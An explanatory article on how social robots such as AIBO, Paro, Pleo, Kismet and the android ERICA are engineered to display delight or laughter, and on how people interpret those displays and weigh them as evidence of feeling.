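# Designed laughter and delight in social robots, and how people read them

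## The robots, and what a display of delight is

Social robots are machines built to interact with people face to face, as toys, companions, therapeutic aids or conversation partners. Some move, make sounds or light up in ways that people take for pleasure. A robot dog wags its tail when patted, a robot seal gives a cry when stroked, and an android laughs when the person opposite it laughs. The best known is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999.

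An AIBO, Sony's robot dog, wanders around the St. Marianna University School of Medicine in Kawasaki. It barks, cocks its head, waddles towards people and "acts happy when petted", according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Manabu Komori, an ear, nose and throat doctor there, told a reporter who visited in November 2026 that the robot helps patients through long waits and has made reluctant children willing to be examined.

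### Five things to keep apart

Suppose a child in that waiting room strokes the robot's back, and its tail starts to wag. Most people would say "it likes that". That phrase combines five claims, each of which someone could check, or fail to check, in a different way.

The wag itself is a *delight display*, a movement, sound, light or laugh designed so that people read it as joy, pleasure or amusement. Nobody disputes that it happens, and it can be filmed.

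The wag may depend on an *internal variable*, a number in the robot's software that changes with events and influences behaviour. Programmers tend to name these variables "affection" or "hunger", for example. A stroke might raise "affection", and a high value might make wagging more likely. An engineer with access to the code can read the number. But the programmer chooses the name, and the software would run the same way if the variable were called "x7".

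The robot would also have a *feeling* if the stroke were pleasant for it, as a stroke presumably is for a living dog. Neither the film nor the number on the screen shows this directly.

An observer makes an *attribution* when they ascribe a mental state to something, in words or in behaviour. A child who says "he's happy" about a robot is making one, and so, arguably, is a child who apologises to the robot after dropping it. Both attributions are facts about the child, so researchers can study them with interviews and video without taking a view on what goes on inside the robot.

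Last comes *evidence for a feeling*, meaning an observation that ought to change how probable we think the feeling is. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the wag:

likelihood ratio = P(wag, if the robot feels pleasure) ÷ P(wag, if it feels nothing)

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who put the odds of a feeling at 1 to 99 and then saw a display with a ratio of 10 should move to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. If the ratio is 1, the odds should stay the same, even if the wag is charming.

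In practice, a display of delight, the internal variable meant to drive it, and people's attachment to the robot do not always occur together. A cheap toy can connect a touch switch straight to a motor, which produces a display with no real internal variable behind it. If the tail motor of a more elaborate robot fails, the variable can rise with no display. People can also become attached to robots that do nothing to look pleased, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Banino (2026) points out in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that some owners name them, decorate them and mourn them when they break down.

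Designers also know the difference between displaying delight and feeling it, and some openly focus on the display. "All that matters is what the user perceives," says Caleb Chung, the inventor of the robot dinosaur Pleo, in O'Reilly's *Pleo*. Chung adds that with organic movement and a few emotional cues, people will supply the rest themselves. He is describing how to get people to attribute feelings to a robot, without claiming that it has or lacks them.

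### Four robots

AIBO came out of a Sony research group that had concluded in the 1990s that robots were not yet good enough for useful work but might be good enough to entertain. Masahiro Fujita, one of its engineers, wanted behaviour complex or unexpected enough that people would keep watching the robot and looking after it. The first model, silver and roughly beagle-shaped, had touch sensors, a camera, a microphone on each side and motors in its legs, neck, mouth and tail. It signalled happiness with green lamps and anger with red ones. Fortune (2017) reported that Sony sold about 150,000 of the dogs before ending the line in 2006, when price wars were hurting its main electronics business. The company brought AIBO back in January 2018 at 198,000 yen, then about $1,700. The new model, the ERS-1000, looks more like a puppy, with small screens for eyes, movable ears, a tail that moves in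 two directions and touch sensors on its head, chin and back. It relies on a paid connection to Sony's servers for much of what it learns. When someone pets it, software turns the touch into a wag or a bark through internal variables.

Pleo is a toy dinosaur modelled on a week-old Camarasaurus. Chung, who had earlier co-created the talking toy Furby, designed it for the start-up Ugobe, which began shipping it in December 2007. The species was chosen partly because a bulky body and a large head leave room to hide motors and sensors. A co-founder of Ugobe recalled on Robohub feeling an urge to pet an early prototype made of hobby motors, wires and shop-bought batteries. In *Pleo*, a review from the month of the launch, Shaw (2007) gave the price as about $350 and described a machine that could express joy, aggression, anger and fear, depending on what its owner did or what happened around it.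 When someone scratches its head, Pleo gives a small display of pleasure, tilting its head and purring. Ugobe went bankrupt in 2009, and the toy's manufacturer took over the product and released a second version in 2011.

Paro is a robot designed as a substitute for the animals that some hospitals and nursing homes use in therapy. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, began work on it in 1993. Paro looks like a baby harp seal, with white fur over twelve touch sensors, and its cries imitate recordings Shibata made of seals on the ice in north-eastern Canada. When someone strokes it, Paro moves its tail, opens and closes its eyes and makes a seal-like sound. Shibata also designed it to repeat actions that have brought a favourable reaction. Most of its users are people with dementia in care homes, and American regulators have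 classed it as a medical device since 2009.

Unlike the other three, ERICA is an android, a robot with the face and body of a young woman, and is not sold in shops. Researchers in Japan, including Tatsuya Kawahara and Hiroshi Ishiguro, presented it in 2016 as a platform for studying conversation. Its display of delight is a laugh. In *Can a robot laugh with you?* (2022), Inoue, Lala and Kawahara gave ERICA software for *shared laughter*, in which one party laughs and the other laughs in response shortly afterwards. *A generative framework for conversational laughter* (2023) observed that almost no conversational machines laughed, partly because people do not understand well why, when and how they themselves laugh.

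In some studies the android ERICA runs on its own software, and in others a hidden person speaks and moves through it, so its laughter may come from either. Researchers call the second arrangement "Wizard of Oz". The difference matters to the people talking with ERICA, and *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) compares how they speak under the two arrangements. In the recordings that Inoue and colleagues used to train the laughter software, actresses in another room produced the laughs that came from ERICA's loudspeaker, so any amusement behind those laughs was human.

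### The market in late 2026

Sony has now discontinued the second AIBO, as it did the first, though less abruptly. On 25 June 2026 it said that it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out, but would continue repairs, spare parts and sales in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Japan Today reported that the cloud service that stores each dog's memories would also continue, and quoted one fan who had been "in a daze" since the announcement. Five months later ABC News reported that the robots had all sold out and that Sony no longer made them. The name may continue, since Sony also said in June that it would keep developing new AIBO products and services, according to TMTPost's *索尼宣布在日本停售人工智能机器狗aibo ERS-1000*, a Chinese trade report.

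Owners who have cancelled their cloud plan can give an unwanted ERS-1000 back to Sony, which services it and places it in a medical or nursing facility, according to PC Gamer's *Sony Japan is launching a 'foster care program'*. So a growing share of the people who meet an AIBO are patients and hospital staff who never chose to buy one. Studies of owners may not apply to them, because people who chose to buy an AIBO may have been readier from the start to see a personality in it.

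Casio sells Moflin, a pet robot that apparently becomes more emotionally expressive the more its owner pets or hugs it. The Jikei University Hospital in Tokyo has used it since February 2026 to keep hospitalised children company. The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) also lists Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat with a new version due in December, and Mirumi, a robot from the start-up Yukai Engineering that clips to a bag and turns its head when it detects a sound or a touch. People find Mirumi cute even though it is very simple.

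In the United States, Colin Angle, who used to run the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, unveiled a furry prototype called the Familiar in May 2026. Its makers expect to start selling it in 2027. They say it will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with, nuzzle them when they are stressed and nudge them when they have been staring at a phone for too long. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, told Banino that success would mean owners who are more connected to their own lives, not more attached to the machine.

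Banino's article shows how easy it is to blur the distinctions above. It moves from the makers' claim that the Familiar recognises moods and responds to them, which is about sensors, variables and displays, to the statement that "to all intents and purposes, it learns how to care". Caring, in the ordinary sense, involves a feeling, and nothing in the description of the prototype bears on whether the robot has feelings. Banino does say later that a Familiar is ultimately a machine.

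### What human laughter is for

A robot's tail wag gets its meaning from dogs and ERICA's laugh from people, so it matters what human laughter means. Some laughs express amusement, but probably only a minority.

Much of the evidence comes from Robert Provine, who studied laughter by watching people in everyday settings because volunteers in a laboratory rarely laugh on request. Scott, Cai and Billing (2022) review this work in *Robert Provine*. When Provine and a colleague asked people to keep diaries of their laughing, smiling and talking, they found that people were about thirty times more likely to laugh in company than alone. When Provine listened in on conversations, the person laughing was most often the speaker, and the remark accompanying the laugh usually wasn't humorous. People laugh to show affection, agreement or understanding, or to be liked.

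People also laugh because someone else is laughing. Scott and colleagues illustrate this with a 1991 BBC radio broadcast in which the cricket commentator Jonathan Agnew made a mild innuendo about a batsman who had failed to step cleanly over his wicket. His colleague Brian Johnston kept talking for about thirty seconds, his voice rising, and then broke down completely. The joke was not very good, and Scott and colleagues suspect that the two men were soon laughing mainly at each other's laughter. Laughter is more contagious between people who know each other, but recorded laughter can set people off too, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a robot a laugh.

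Listeners can to some extent tell a *spontaneous* laugh from a *volitional* one, which a person produces deliberately. Researchers think that partly separate systems in the brain produce the two kinds. *Laughter and culture* (Bryant and Bainbridge, 2022) describes an experiment in which 884 listeners from 21 societies heard 36 laughs, half of each kind, and judged each one "real" or "fake". Average accuracy ranged from 56 to 69 per cent across the societies, where guessing would give 50. The true ability may be somewhat better, because the experimenters counted every laugh from a conversation between friends as spontaneous, and some of those were probably volitional. Listeners who correctly called one of these "fake" would have been marked wrong. Even so, people fairly often misjudge a laugh they hear on its own. Bryant and Bainbridge add that most "fake" laughs are probably not attempts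 to deceive anyone, but an ordinary part of conversation, much like nodding.

The feeling behind a laugh can be joy or playfulness, but also embarrassment, derision or pleasure in someone else's misfortune (*Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*). Some researchers doubt that laughter is mainly for reporting a feeling. Curran, McKeown and colleagues (2018) set out two accounts in *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation of Laughter*. On the *representational* account, a laugh carries information about the laugher's emotional state, which the listener decodes. On the *affect-induction* account, a laugh serves to change how the listener feels.

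Upham, Serdar and Jensenius (2026), in *Laughter in the making*, lean towards the second view. They treat laughter as an ambiguous signal whose meaning depends on the situation, and draw on a scheme that sorts laughs by whether they reward another person, maintain a bond or assert rank. In their recordings of dance lessons and rehearsals, people laughed when a step went well, but also to admit mistakes and to get through moments when nobody was sure what came next.

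The two accounts are compatible, and most laughs probably both report a feeling and affect the listener. But the accounts have different consequences for robots. If a laugh is a report, a robot with no feeling to report is giving an empty one, whereas if a laugh is a way of affecting the listener, a robot's laugh could have much of that effect whether or not the robot feels anything.

Inoue and colleagues needed a simpler scheme for ERICA and settled on two types of laugh. A *mirthful laugh* expresses amusement or a positive mood. A *social laugh* is polite and usually quieter, and keeps a conversation going without expressing amusement. This division differs from the one between spontaneous and volitional laughter, which concerns how the body produces the sound. The two types can also be hard to tell apart. When five people separately sorted 268 of the actresses' laughs, all five agreed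 on only 116, or 43 per cent. They heard each laugh without the conversation around it, which would have made the task harder.

ERICA can produce both types of laugh, and its social laugh is a borderline display of delight. A listener who reads it correctly will take it as polite, and would not think that a person who laughed the same way was amused.

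## How a robot pet arrives at a happy display

When an AIBO wags its tail after being stroked, the movement is the last step in a loop that its software repeats while the robot is on. Sensors register what is happening, the program adjusts its internal variables and selects one of several competing behaviours, and the motors produce the movement. Most public knowledge of this loop comes from Sony's patents and from a research version that the company built with Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. These published designs show how the engineers approached the problem, but the code in the robots that Sony sold is proprietary, so a given AIBO may work differently.

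The engineers openly wanted the loop to make the robot seem alive. Arkin writes in *Moving Up the Food Chain* that a principal goal of entertainment robotics is to give people "the illusion of life in a robot". Fujita wanted behaviour complex enough to hold people's attention, and also saw complexity as the way to make a pet robot look lifelike. A robot that answered every pat with the same wag would soon look mechanical.

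Arkin was also wary of the word "emotion", which he called nebulous. He preferred "motivation", the term used in ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. He wanted to know what a robot with "emotions", however defined, can do that a robot without them cannot. He left it to others to decide which animals have emotions, since he doubted the answer would help anyone build a better robot.

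### The research version of 2001

In *Ethological Modeling and Architecture for an Entertainment Robot* (2001), Fujita, Hasegawa, Takagi and Arkin based their plan for a robot on an existing *ethogram* of the domestic dog, which is a catalogue of the species' behaviour. The plan had twelve groups of behaviour, or *subsystems*, and more than 140 smaller modules. Friendly tail-wagging belongs to the subsystem for seeking attention and care, along with whining, pawing and licking faces. The researchers also listed motivational variables that they hoped to add eventually, including "happiness/love", guilt, spite and loyalty.

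The version they ran on an AIBO was much smaller, with parts of three subsystems and eight basic actions in all. The *investigative* subsystem made the robot walk around, the *ingestive* one made it eat or drink, and the *play* one made it interact with a person, for example by giving a paw. They did not implement the tail wag they had classified as friendly.

This version used only its colour camera for sensing. Fujita and colleagues put the robot in a walled square 120 centimetres across with coloured circles 12 centimetres wide. Red stood for FOOD, blue for WATER and green for MASTER, and the robot could recognise nothing else.

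The program kept six internal variables: nourishment, moisture, bladder, tiredness, curiosity and affection. Each fell over time and rose while the robot carried out the matching behaviour.

Six more variables, the *instinct variables*, worked to keep the internal variables within set bounds. These were hunger, thirst, elimination, tiredness, curiosity and affection. Three of these names also appear among the internal variables, but with a different meaning. Nourishment, for example, is an internal level, and hunger is the push to raise it. Likewise, the instinct called "affection" is closer to a need for affection. The program used the instinct variables to compute a motivation, written Mot, for each behaviour.

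Motivation alone does not produce behaviour, because a hungry dog with no food in sight cannot eat. The program therefore also computed a *release value*, RM, for each behaviour. The name comes from the ethologists' term "release mechanism", for the way an outside stimulus sets off a behaviour. RM depended on what the camera had recognised and, for instance, how far away it was. The program then combined the two into a behaviour value, V:

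V[I] = f(RM[I], Mot[I])

The symbol I stands for one particular behaviour. Fujita and colleagues give the function f as a graph, not a formula. Both inputs matter, so a robot strongly motivated to eat did not select eating unless it also saw something relevant, and seeing food was not enough if its motivation was low.

The robot selected an action by working down a tree. The subsystems competed first, then the options inside the winning subsystem, until a single action was left. At each level, the competing behaviours suppressed one another (*lateral inhibition*), which kept the robot from switching rapidly back and forth between two behaviours with nearly equal values. The chosen command then went to a *finite-state machine*, a program that steps through a fixed set of states. This program held the exact sequence of movements.

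Fujita and colleagues recorded these numbers while the robot moved around the square. The instinct variables rose, then fell when the robot performed the matching action. In some periods a motivation was high but nothing suitable was in view, so the robot walked around investigating. An observer might well have said it was looking for something. The experiment shows that the mechanism worked as its designers intended in a very simple world, but it did not test whether observers saw pleasure.

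### Where happiness enters

Arkin describes a further part, the *instinct/emotion model*, that adds a representation of happiness to the loop. The model has six basic emotions, which the designers took from the psychologist Paul Ekman: happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. Each has a place in a three-dimensional space of pleasantness, arousal and confidence.

*Pleasantness* is high when internal variables such as hunger and thirst stay within preset ranges. *Arousal* follows a daily rhythm and also changes when something unexpected happens. *Confidence* depends on how certain the robot's recognition of outside stimuli is. Happiness presumably corresponds to high pleasantness. The emotion values then influence which behaviours the program can select.

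Pleasantness in this sense measures balance, which is closer to "all is well" than to enjoying something in particular. A stroke would raise it only by bringing some variable, presumably affection, back into range. If affection was already in range, another stroke would add nothing. A charged and rested robot could also score fairly high with nobody near it, at least until its need for affection grew. This makes the score a little odd as a way to help a pet look pleased to see its owner.

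Arkin acknowledges that these models have "relatively little complexity". Sony still thought the approach worth extending, and Fujita, Hasegawa and Takagi (2002) applied it to SDR, a small humanoid robot, in *An Ethological and Emotional Basis for Human-Robot Interaction*.

### From a stroke to a wag

Sony's patents describe a more direct method, in which stroking the robot adds points to its joy. The fullest account is *Robot apparatus, control method thereof, and method for judging character* (Sabe, Hasegawa and Inoue, 2003), an application that Sony first filed in Japan in November 1999. It describes a four-legged pet robot with a pressure sensor on its head, but does not link the design to a particular AIBO model.

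The software in this design first classifies the touch. A stroke raises joy. A "pat" raises anger, which sounds strange until one sees that the English text equates patting with scolding, so the word evidently means a smack. Joy is one of six emotions, each with a value from 0 to 100, and the program updates them at regular intervals with this rule:

E[t+1] = E[t] + k × ΔE[t]

E[t] is the emotion's current value. ΔE[t] is the change the program calculates from recent events, elapsed time and the other emotions. The factor k is a sensitivity that the designers set separately for each emotion, so a robot can be quick to anger but slow to cheer up.

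A stroke could lead to a wag by raising the robot's joy. Suppose the robot is sitting with its joy at 40, the stroke produces a ΔE of 30, and k is 0.5. Joy then rises to 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. These numbers are invented because Sony's code is proprietary.

Before the tail moves, the program checks a table for the robot's current state, which lists the conditions for leaving that state and the states that may come next. In the patent's sample table, one condition is a joy value between 50 and 100. A joy value of 55 meets it, so the program makes a weighted random choice, where the weights might be 60 per cent for wagging the tail, 25 per cent for barking and 15 per cent for tilting the head. In this example, it chooses wagging.

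Other parts of the program may propose actions at the same moment, such as a response to a low battery. A switching module lets through the action with the highest priority. If that is the tail wag, the module sends an abstract command, such as "JOY", to the output software. This software converts the command into motor positions that swing the tail, sound for the speaker and signals for the lights that serve as eyes.

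If someone had scolded the robot earlier and its joy stood at 20, the same stroke would raise it only to 35, and the robot would not wag. A second stroke would bring it to 50, which is just enough. An owner could easily see this as a dog slowly warming up again after being scolded, and the design does include a memory of the scolding, stored as a lower joy value.

*Robot, method of robot control, and program recording medium* (Nagatsuka and Inoue, 2006) describes a related design in which every emotion, including joy, loses some of its strength at regular intervals. If joy fell by two points each time, the robot at 55 would drop below 50 after three intervals. The emotions also affect one another, so a high level of delight lowers anger and hatred. Each emotion has its own threshold, and only the strongest of those above their thresholds reaches the software that controls the limbs, head,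 tail, sounds and lights.

The effect of touch can also depend on what the robot is doing. In *Robot apparatus*, another Sony patent from the same period, a stroke on the head raises "delight" if the robot is greeting the user but leaves it unchanged if the robot is in the middle of a task. The stated reason is to keep the robot from expressing an "unnatural emotion of delight" when someone strokes it out of mischief. So the designers adjusted the variable itself, not only the movement, to fit what a person would find believable.

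The same patent shows how the robot can respond to one gesture in several ways. If the user holds a hand under the robot's nose, it gives its paw. If its battery is low, it licks the hand instead. If its anger is above a threshold, it turns its head away "in a huff", whatever its battery level. If someone has just stroked its head, it gives its paw "with joy". The strength of an emotion can also set the speed and size of a movement and the pitch and loudness of a sound.

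Petting also has a slower effect. In the design by Sabe and colleagues, a stroke counts as praise and makes the robot more likely to repeat the action it just performed, while a smack makes it less likely to. An owner who tends to stroke the robot when it wags is training it to wag more. After some months, how much it wags would partly reflect the owner's habits.

A later Sony patent application, *Behavior controlling system and behavior controlling method for robot* (2005), describes giving each behaviour two priorities, one based on the robot's own state and the other on the state of whoever it is interacting with. A weighting sets how much each priority counts. With most of the weight on the other party's state, a robot could put on a cheerful display largely because of how the person was doing, even if its own state gave that display a low priority.

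### The product as sold

*エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発* (藤田, 景山 and colleagues, 2003), a short Japanese paper by Sony engineers led by Masahiro Fujita, describes the AIBOs sold to the public. It lists a large store of movements, behaviour that depends partly on chance, an instinct and emotion model, learning from the user, and "growth" through changes to the behaviour tables over time. People made most of the posture movements by hand with motion-editing software, while a program generated the walking. So when one of these robots lay down or got up in an appealing way, it was usually playing back a movement that a person had composed.

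The engineers wrote that these features give users the impression that the robot behaves *as if* it had instincts and emotions, and encourage people to empathise with it.

Sony told its customers something stronger. A page in the manual for the ERS-111, an early AIBO, has the heading *A psychological peek into your robot* and states that AIBO "is sensitive to and can feel emotions such as joy". It then lists the situations in which owners may see each emotion:

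| Emotion | When owners may see it |
|---|---|
| Joy | AIBO plays with a ball, sees a colour it likes, receives approval or is busy with a favourite activity |
| Sadness | It cannot find anyone to play with, or cannot find a ball or something else it likes |
| Anger | It sees a colour it dislikes, has to stay on its station when it is ready to go, or gets a scolding |
| Surprise | Someone suddenly grabs its attention, or there is a loud sound |
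| Fear | It finds a large gap in the floor, or cannot get up after a fall |
| Discontent | Someone shows it a colour it dislikes, or its anger towards someone grows |

This list is probably quite a good guide to the software. The robot's sensors could detect colours, balls, loud sounds, falls and scoldings, and an owner who knew the list could make the robot's behaviour more predictable. Stroking isn't named, but "receives approval" presumably covers it. Nothing in the engineers' descriptions supports the word "feel", and they didn't need it to explain how the robot worked. A sentence in a manual is very weak evidence for or against the idea that variables like these could ever amount to feeling.

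### Kismet, a robot that smiles at praise

Kismet was an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around the time of the first AIBO. Fifteen of its motors moved facial features such as the eyelids, lips and ears. Breazeal (1998) modelled its relationship with people on an infant's with a caretaker. An infant's emotional responses give the caretaker clues about what it needs and whether it is bored or overstimulated. Kismet's expressions served the same purpose, so the person looking at its face became part of the robot's control loop.

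Like AIBO, Kismet had variables that the program tried to keep within a range. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes three *drives*: to be with people, to play with toys and to rest. Kismet could get too little or too much stimulation for either of the first two. The social drive moved towards "lonely" when nobody was around and towards "overwhelmed" when a person came too close or moved too much. In between, it contributed to a contented state.

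The program gave each significant event three scores between −1250 and +1250. *Arousal* stood for how stirring the event was, *valence* for how favourable it was, and *stance* for whether the robot should approach or withdraw. A threatening toy, for example, got 1200 for arousal and −1000 for both valence and stance. Praise, which Kismet detected from the speaker's tone of voice, got a positive valence and a slightly raised arousal score. Breazeal assigned these values by hand, much as an engineer wrote the rule in Sony's patents that stroking raises joy.

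Kismet's joy could come from praise or from reaching a goal. Each emotion had its own level of activation:

A = E + B + P − δ

E measures how well the current scores fit a given emotion. B is a fixed offset that makes the emotion easier or harder to set off. P is a bonus for an emotion that is already active, which keeps the robot from switching too quickly, and δ makes the emotion fade, usually within seconds. The emotion with the highest activation, if it was strong enough, controlled the face, voice and posture, so the robot smiled when that emotion was joy.

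Each of Kismet's emotions had two thresholds, a lower one for the expression and a higher one for the matching behaviour. If someone shook a toy too close to its face, the robot looked frightened before it turned away, which gave the person a chance to stop. The expression was a blend of nine basic poses, weighted by the three scores, so a smile could be faint or broad. AIBO's engineers relied more on pre-made movements.

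Breazeal also chose her words carefully, putting "emotion" in quotation marks when she meant an analogy with animals or people and using a separate typeface for the software processes. Her robot could be said to have a working model of joy with at least as much justification as the ERS-111, but she claimed much less for it than Sony claimed for AIBO in its manual.

### Paro and Pleo

Paro's designers have emphasised what the robot does for people more than how it decides to move. Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, call it a "mental commit robot", one built to have psychological, physiological and social effects on people through physical contact. They measured the mood of the elderly people who used it. Paro senses touch, sight and sound, and its control system generates three kinds of behaviour: proactive, reactive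 and physiological. A cry in response to being stroked would count as reactive. Because Paro tends to repeat whatever has brought a favourable response, its users shape its behaviour over time, much as owners would shape that of the robot in the patent by Sabe and colleagues.

When someone scratches Pleo's head, the robot tilts it and purrs. A direct link from the touch sensor to the motors and speaker could produce this response, but so could a joy variable like the one in Sony's patents, so we can't identify the kind of mechanism from the response alone.

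One way to tell these apart from the outside is to scratch the robot's head after handling it roughly, after leaving it alone for an hour, and ten times in a row. If the response changed with this recent history, the robot must have kept some trace of it, whereas an identical response each time would give no reason to suppose that an internal variable was involved. A reviewer in 2007 reported that Pleo's expressions of joy, anger and fear depended on how its owner treated it, which suggests such a trace but falls well short of a controlled test.

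### When the loop breaks down

Fujita and colleagues found a fault in their design. When hunger was high and only water was in view, the robot chose the ingestive subsystem but had no suitable behavior within it. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose V is the release value (RM) multiplied by the motivation (Mot). At the top level, hunger gives the ingestive subsystem a motivation of 0.9 and the water gives it a release value of 0.9, so V is 0.81 and the subsystem wins easily. One level down, eating has a motivation of 0.9 but a release value of only 0.1, because there is no food. Drinking has a release value of 0.9 but a motivation of only 0.1, because the robot isn't thirsty, so V is 0.09 for both behaviors.

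The top level of the tree had combined a reason to eat with an opportunity to drink, as if both belonged to the same action. Fujita and colleagues concluded that arranging the tree better would avoid this. The same could happen with a display of delight. The robot might select a "social" group of behaviours because its need for affection is high and a person is in view, even though no action in the group suits both.

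Breazeal met a similar problem when an early version of Kismet averaged all the scores. If the robot was tired and a threatening toy appeared, the low arousal from tiredness cancelled out the high arousal from the threat. The average was only mildly negative, so Kismet did not try to escape. She changed the program so that each emotion used only the scores relevant to it.

A robot's body can also delay or prevent a happy display. The robot in *Robot apparatus* cannot go straight from sprawling on the floor to standing, so the software must plan a route through an intermediate posture, which delays any display that requires standing. Some displays are impossible from certain postures. If the robot tried to raise both front legs and cheer while standing, it would probably fall over. One version of the design rejects commands that the robot cannot carry out directly from its current posture,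 so the robot's delight could be at its maximum without being displayed.

Competition between emotions can also keep a robot from showing delight. In Nagatsuka and Inoue's design, a robot with delight at 70 and anger at 75, both above their thresholds, would pass on only the anger. If no emotion is above its threshold, the module passes on nothing, even if several values are well above zero. An owner who sees no wag therefore cannot conclude that the joy variable is low.

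A robot pet can also act happy when no one has touched it. Nagatsuka and Inoue describe robots that send each other their strongest emotion by radio, so one robot's emotion value can change because of another's. They also describe connecting the robot to a personal computer that controls its emotions and actions, so someone could make it act delighted from a keyboard.

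## How movement, sound and laughter are shaped to look like joy

A designer must decide what joy should look like on a robot pet's body before the software can send the motors a command such as "JOY". This takes some thought because most robots cannot smile and many have only a few moving parts. Designers borrow from dogs, people and cartoon characters. They then usually test the result by showing it to people and asking what emotion they see.

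### Ears, tail, speed and light

MiRo is a small animal-like robot for companionship, therapy and teaching that resembles no single species. Ghafurian, Lakatos and Dautenhahn (2022), in *The zoomorphic Miro robot's affective expression design and perceived appearance*, published instructions for eleven of its expressions. They based the happy one largely on dogs greeting their owners. For the ears they turned to studies of rabbits and mice, since MiRo has ears like a rabbit's that can rotate but not bend. Four of the eleven look like this:

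| | Happy | Excited | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Almost open | Fully open | Fully open | Half closed |
| Neck | Moves up and down at moderate speed | Moves up and down very fast | Half down | Down |
| Ears | Angled forward | Angled forward | Angled outward | Angled outward |
| Tail | Up, wagging widely | Up, wagging widely and fast | Up and still | Down and still |
| Light | Orange | Red | Red | Light brown |
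| Other movement | Slight movements left and right | Movements left and right, fast head movements | Sudden move forward, then slightly back | Head sinks slowly, body turns slowly aside |

The happy and excited versions differ mainly in speed, and the emotions viewers saw in them overlapped. The 116 people who watched the clips could pick more than one emotion for each. For the happy clip, 64 picked "happy", 30 "calm" and 27 "excited". For the excited clip, 82 picked "excited" and 59 "happy".

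Macdonald, Bretin and Elsayed (2024) tested a robot's expressions on 28 people in virtual reality and found that they often assumed tail movements were happy. Real dogs also wag for other reasons. In *Humans attribute emotions to a robot that shows simple behavioural patterns*, Gácsi and colleagues (2016) filmed a trained Belgian malinois acting out several emotions. The dog wagged its tail in both the joyful and angry clips, and 19 per cent of viewers mistook the angry clip for joy. A robot that wags only when its joy variable is high would be easier to read than a dog.

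The direction of a robot's movement also affects how people read it. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a robot that could move in only two ways. People read movement upwards or towards them as more positive, and movement downwards or away from them as more negative.

A robot that approaches someone can look threatening as well as joyful, so it may need sound to make the difference clear. Besides the dog, Gácsi and colleagues filmed a PeopleBot, a wheeled machine with a touchscreen at chest height, one working arm and no face. To show joy, it approached the viewer, raised the arm, moved its fingers and turned partly round. To show anger, it also approached, but swung the arm several times. The researchers added chirps like those of the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, altered according to a rule from the study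 of animal calls. The joyful chirps were high and fairly clear, with fast pulses. The angry ones were just as fast but low and noisy, and the sad ones were drawn out, with a falling pitch. Even with these sounds, 22 per cent of viewers mistook the robot's anger for joy, though nobody mistook its joy for anger.

Coloured light seems to be the weakest of these cues, partly because designers don't agree on what each colour means. Green meant happiness on the first AIBO, but on MiRo orange means happiness and green means both calm and disgust. MiRo also uses red for both anger and excitement. In the virtual-reality test, 61 per cent of answers were right for a chirping sound meant to convey happiness, but only 37 per cent were right for a pink light meant to convey the same thing.

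### Why Paro is a seal

Paro's cries imitate recordings of real seals, but few of the people who hold one have ever heard a baby harp seal. Most can't tell whether a cry is contented, or whether a real seal would make it when stroked, whereas anyone who has stroked a cat would notice what a robot cat gets wrong. Paro's designer, Shibata, wrote in 2007 that the robot was meant to look cute without inviting an easy comparison with a real animal. He told Nagoya University that people accept less familiar animals better as robots "because we are not familiar with how they behave naturally".

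Some evidence suggests that people judge a robot animal partly by what they know of the real one. A comparison of dog, cat and seal versions found that the dogs and cats raised people's expectations, according to Cosmos' *Pleased to meet you*. In *Subjective Evaluation of Seal Robot*, Shibata, Wada and Tanie recall earlier interviews about a robot cat and a robot seal, in which people's knowledge of the animal strongly influenced their opinion of the robot. But the two robots probably differed in more than familiarity. Touching the robots also improved people's opinions, and Paro, a robot seal, is very pleasant to hold. Shibata gave it warmth, soft fur and a weight of 2.7 kilograms so that it would feel like a baby or a pet in someone's arms.

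Knowing an animal well doesn't seem to make people much better at reading a robot copy's emotions, though it may make them more critical of the copy. Gácsi and colleagues found that dog owners recognised the emotions of the dog and the robot no better than other people did. Ghafurian and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of having a pet, although only 13 of their participants had never had one.

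People who don't know what a happy seal sounds like probably interpret a robot seal's cries by their timing. A cry just after someone strokes the robot sounds like a response to the touch, but the same cry an hour later is ambiguous.

Most tests use video clips, in which the robot isn't reacting to the viewer. In *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*, Lakatos, Gácsi and colleagues (2014) had people play with a robot in person. The robot, MogiRobi, had two ear-like flaps and an antenna at the back, and an experimenter secretly controlled it from the next room. When the participant took out one of two balls, the robot raised its flaps and wagged its raised antenna, and it fetched the ball when the person threw it. When the participant took out the other ball, the robot lowered its flaps and antenna and backed away.

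Each participant then had a minute to play with either ball. The researchers analysed data from 48 people, after excluding another 23 because of faults in the robot or the procedure. The typical participant spent 97 per cent of the minute with the ball that the robot seemed to like. People also reacted more positively during the happy display, for example by praising or thanking the robot, and gave fewer commands. The robot's behaviour clearly affected theirs, but not purely because it looked happy, since a ball that the robot fetches is also more fun than one it runs away from.

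### What a recognition test measures

Researchers usually test a display by asking people to name the emotion it shows. People often choose from a list, which is convenient but inflates recognition scores.

Some of the right answers are luck. With six options, a person guessing blindly will be right about 17 per cent of the time. If a share k of viewers recognise the display and the rest guess evenly among n options, the expected score is:

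score = k + (1 − k) ÷ n

The test by Macdonald and colleagues had six options: five emotions and "None". By this formula, the happy chirps' score of 61 per cent means that about 53 per cent of viewers recognised them as happy rather than guessing. The pink light's score falls from 37 per cent to about 24.

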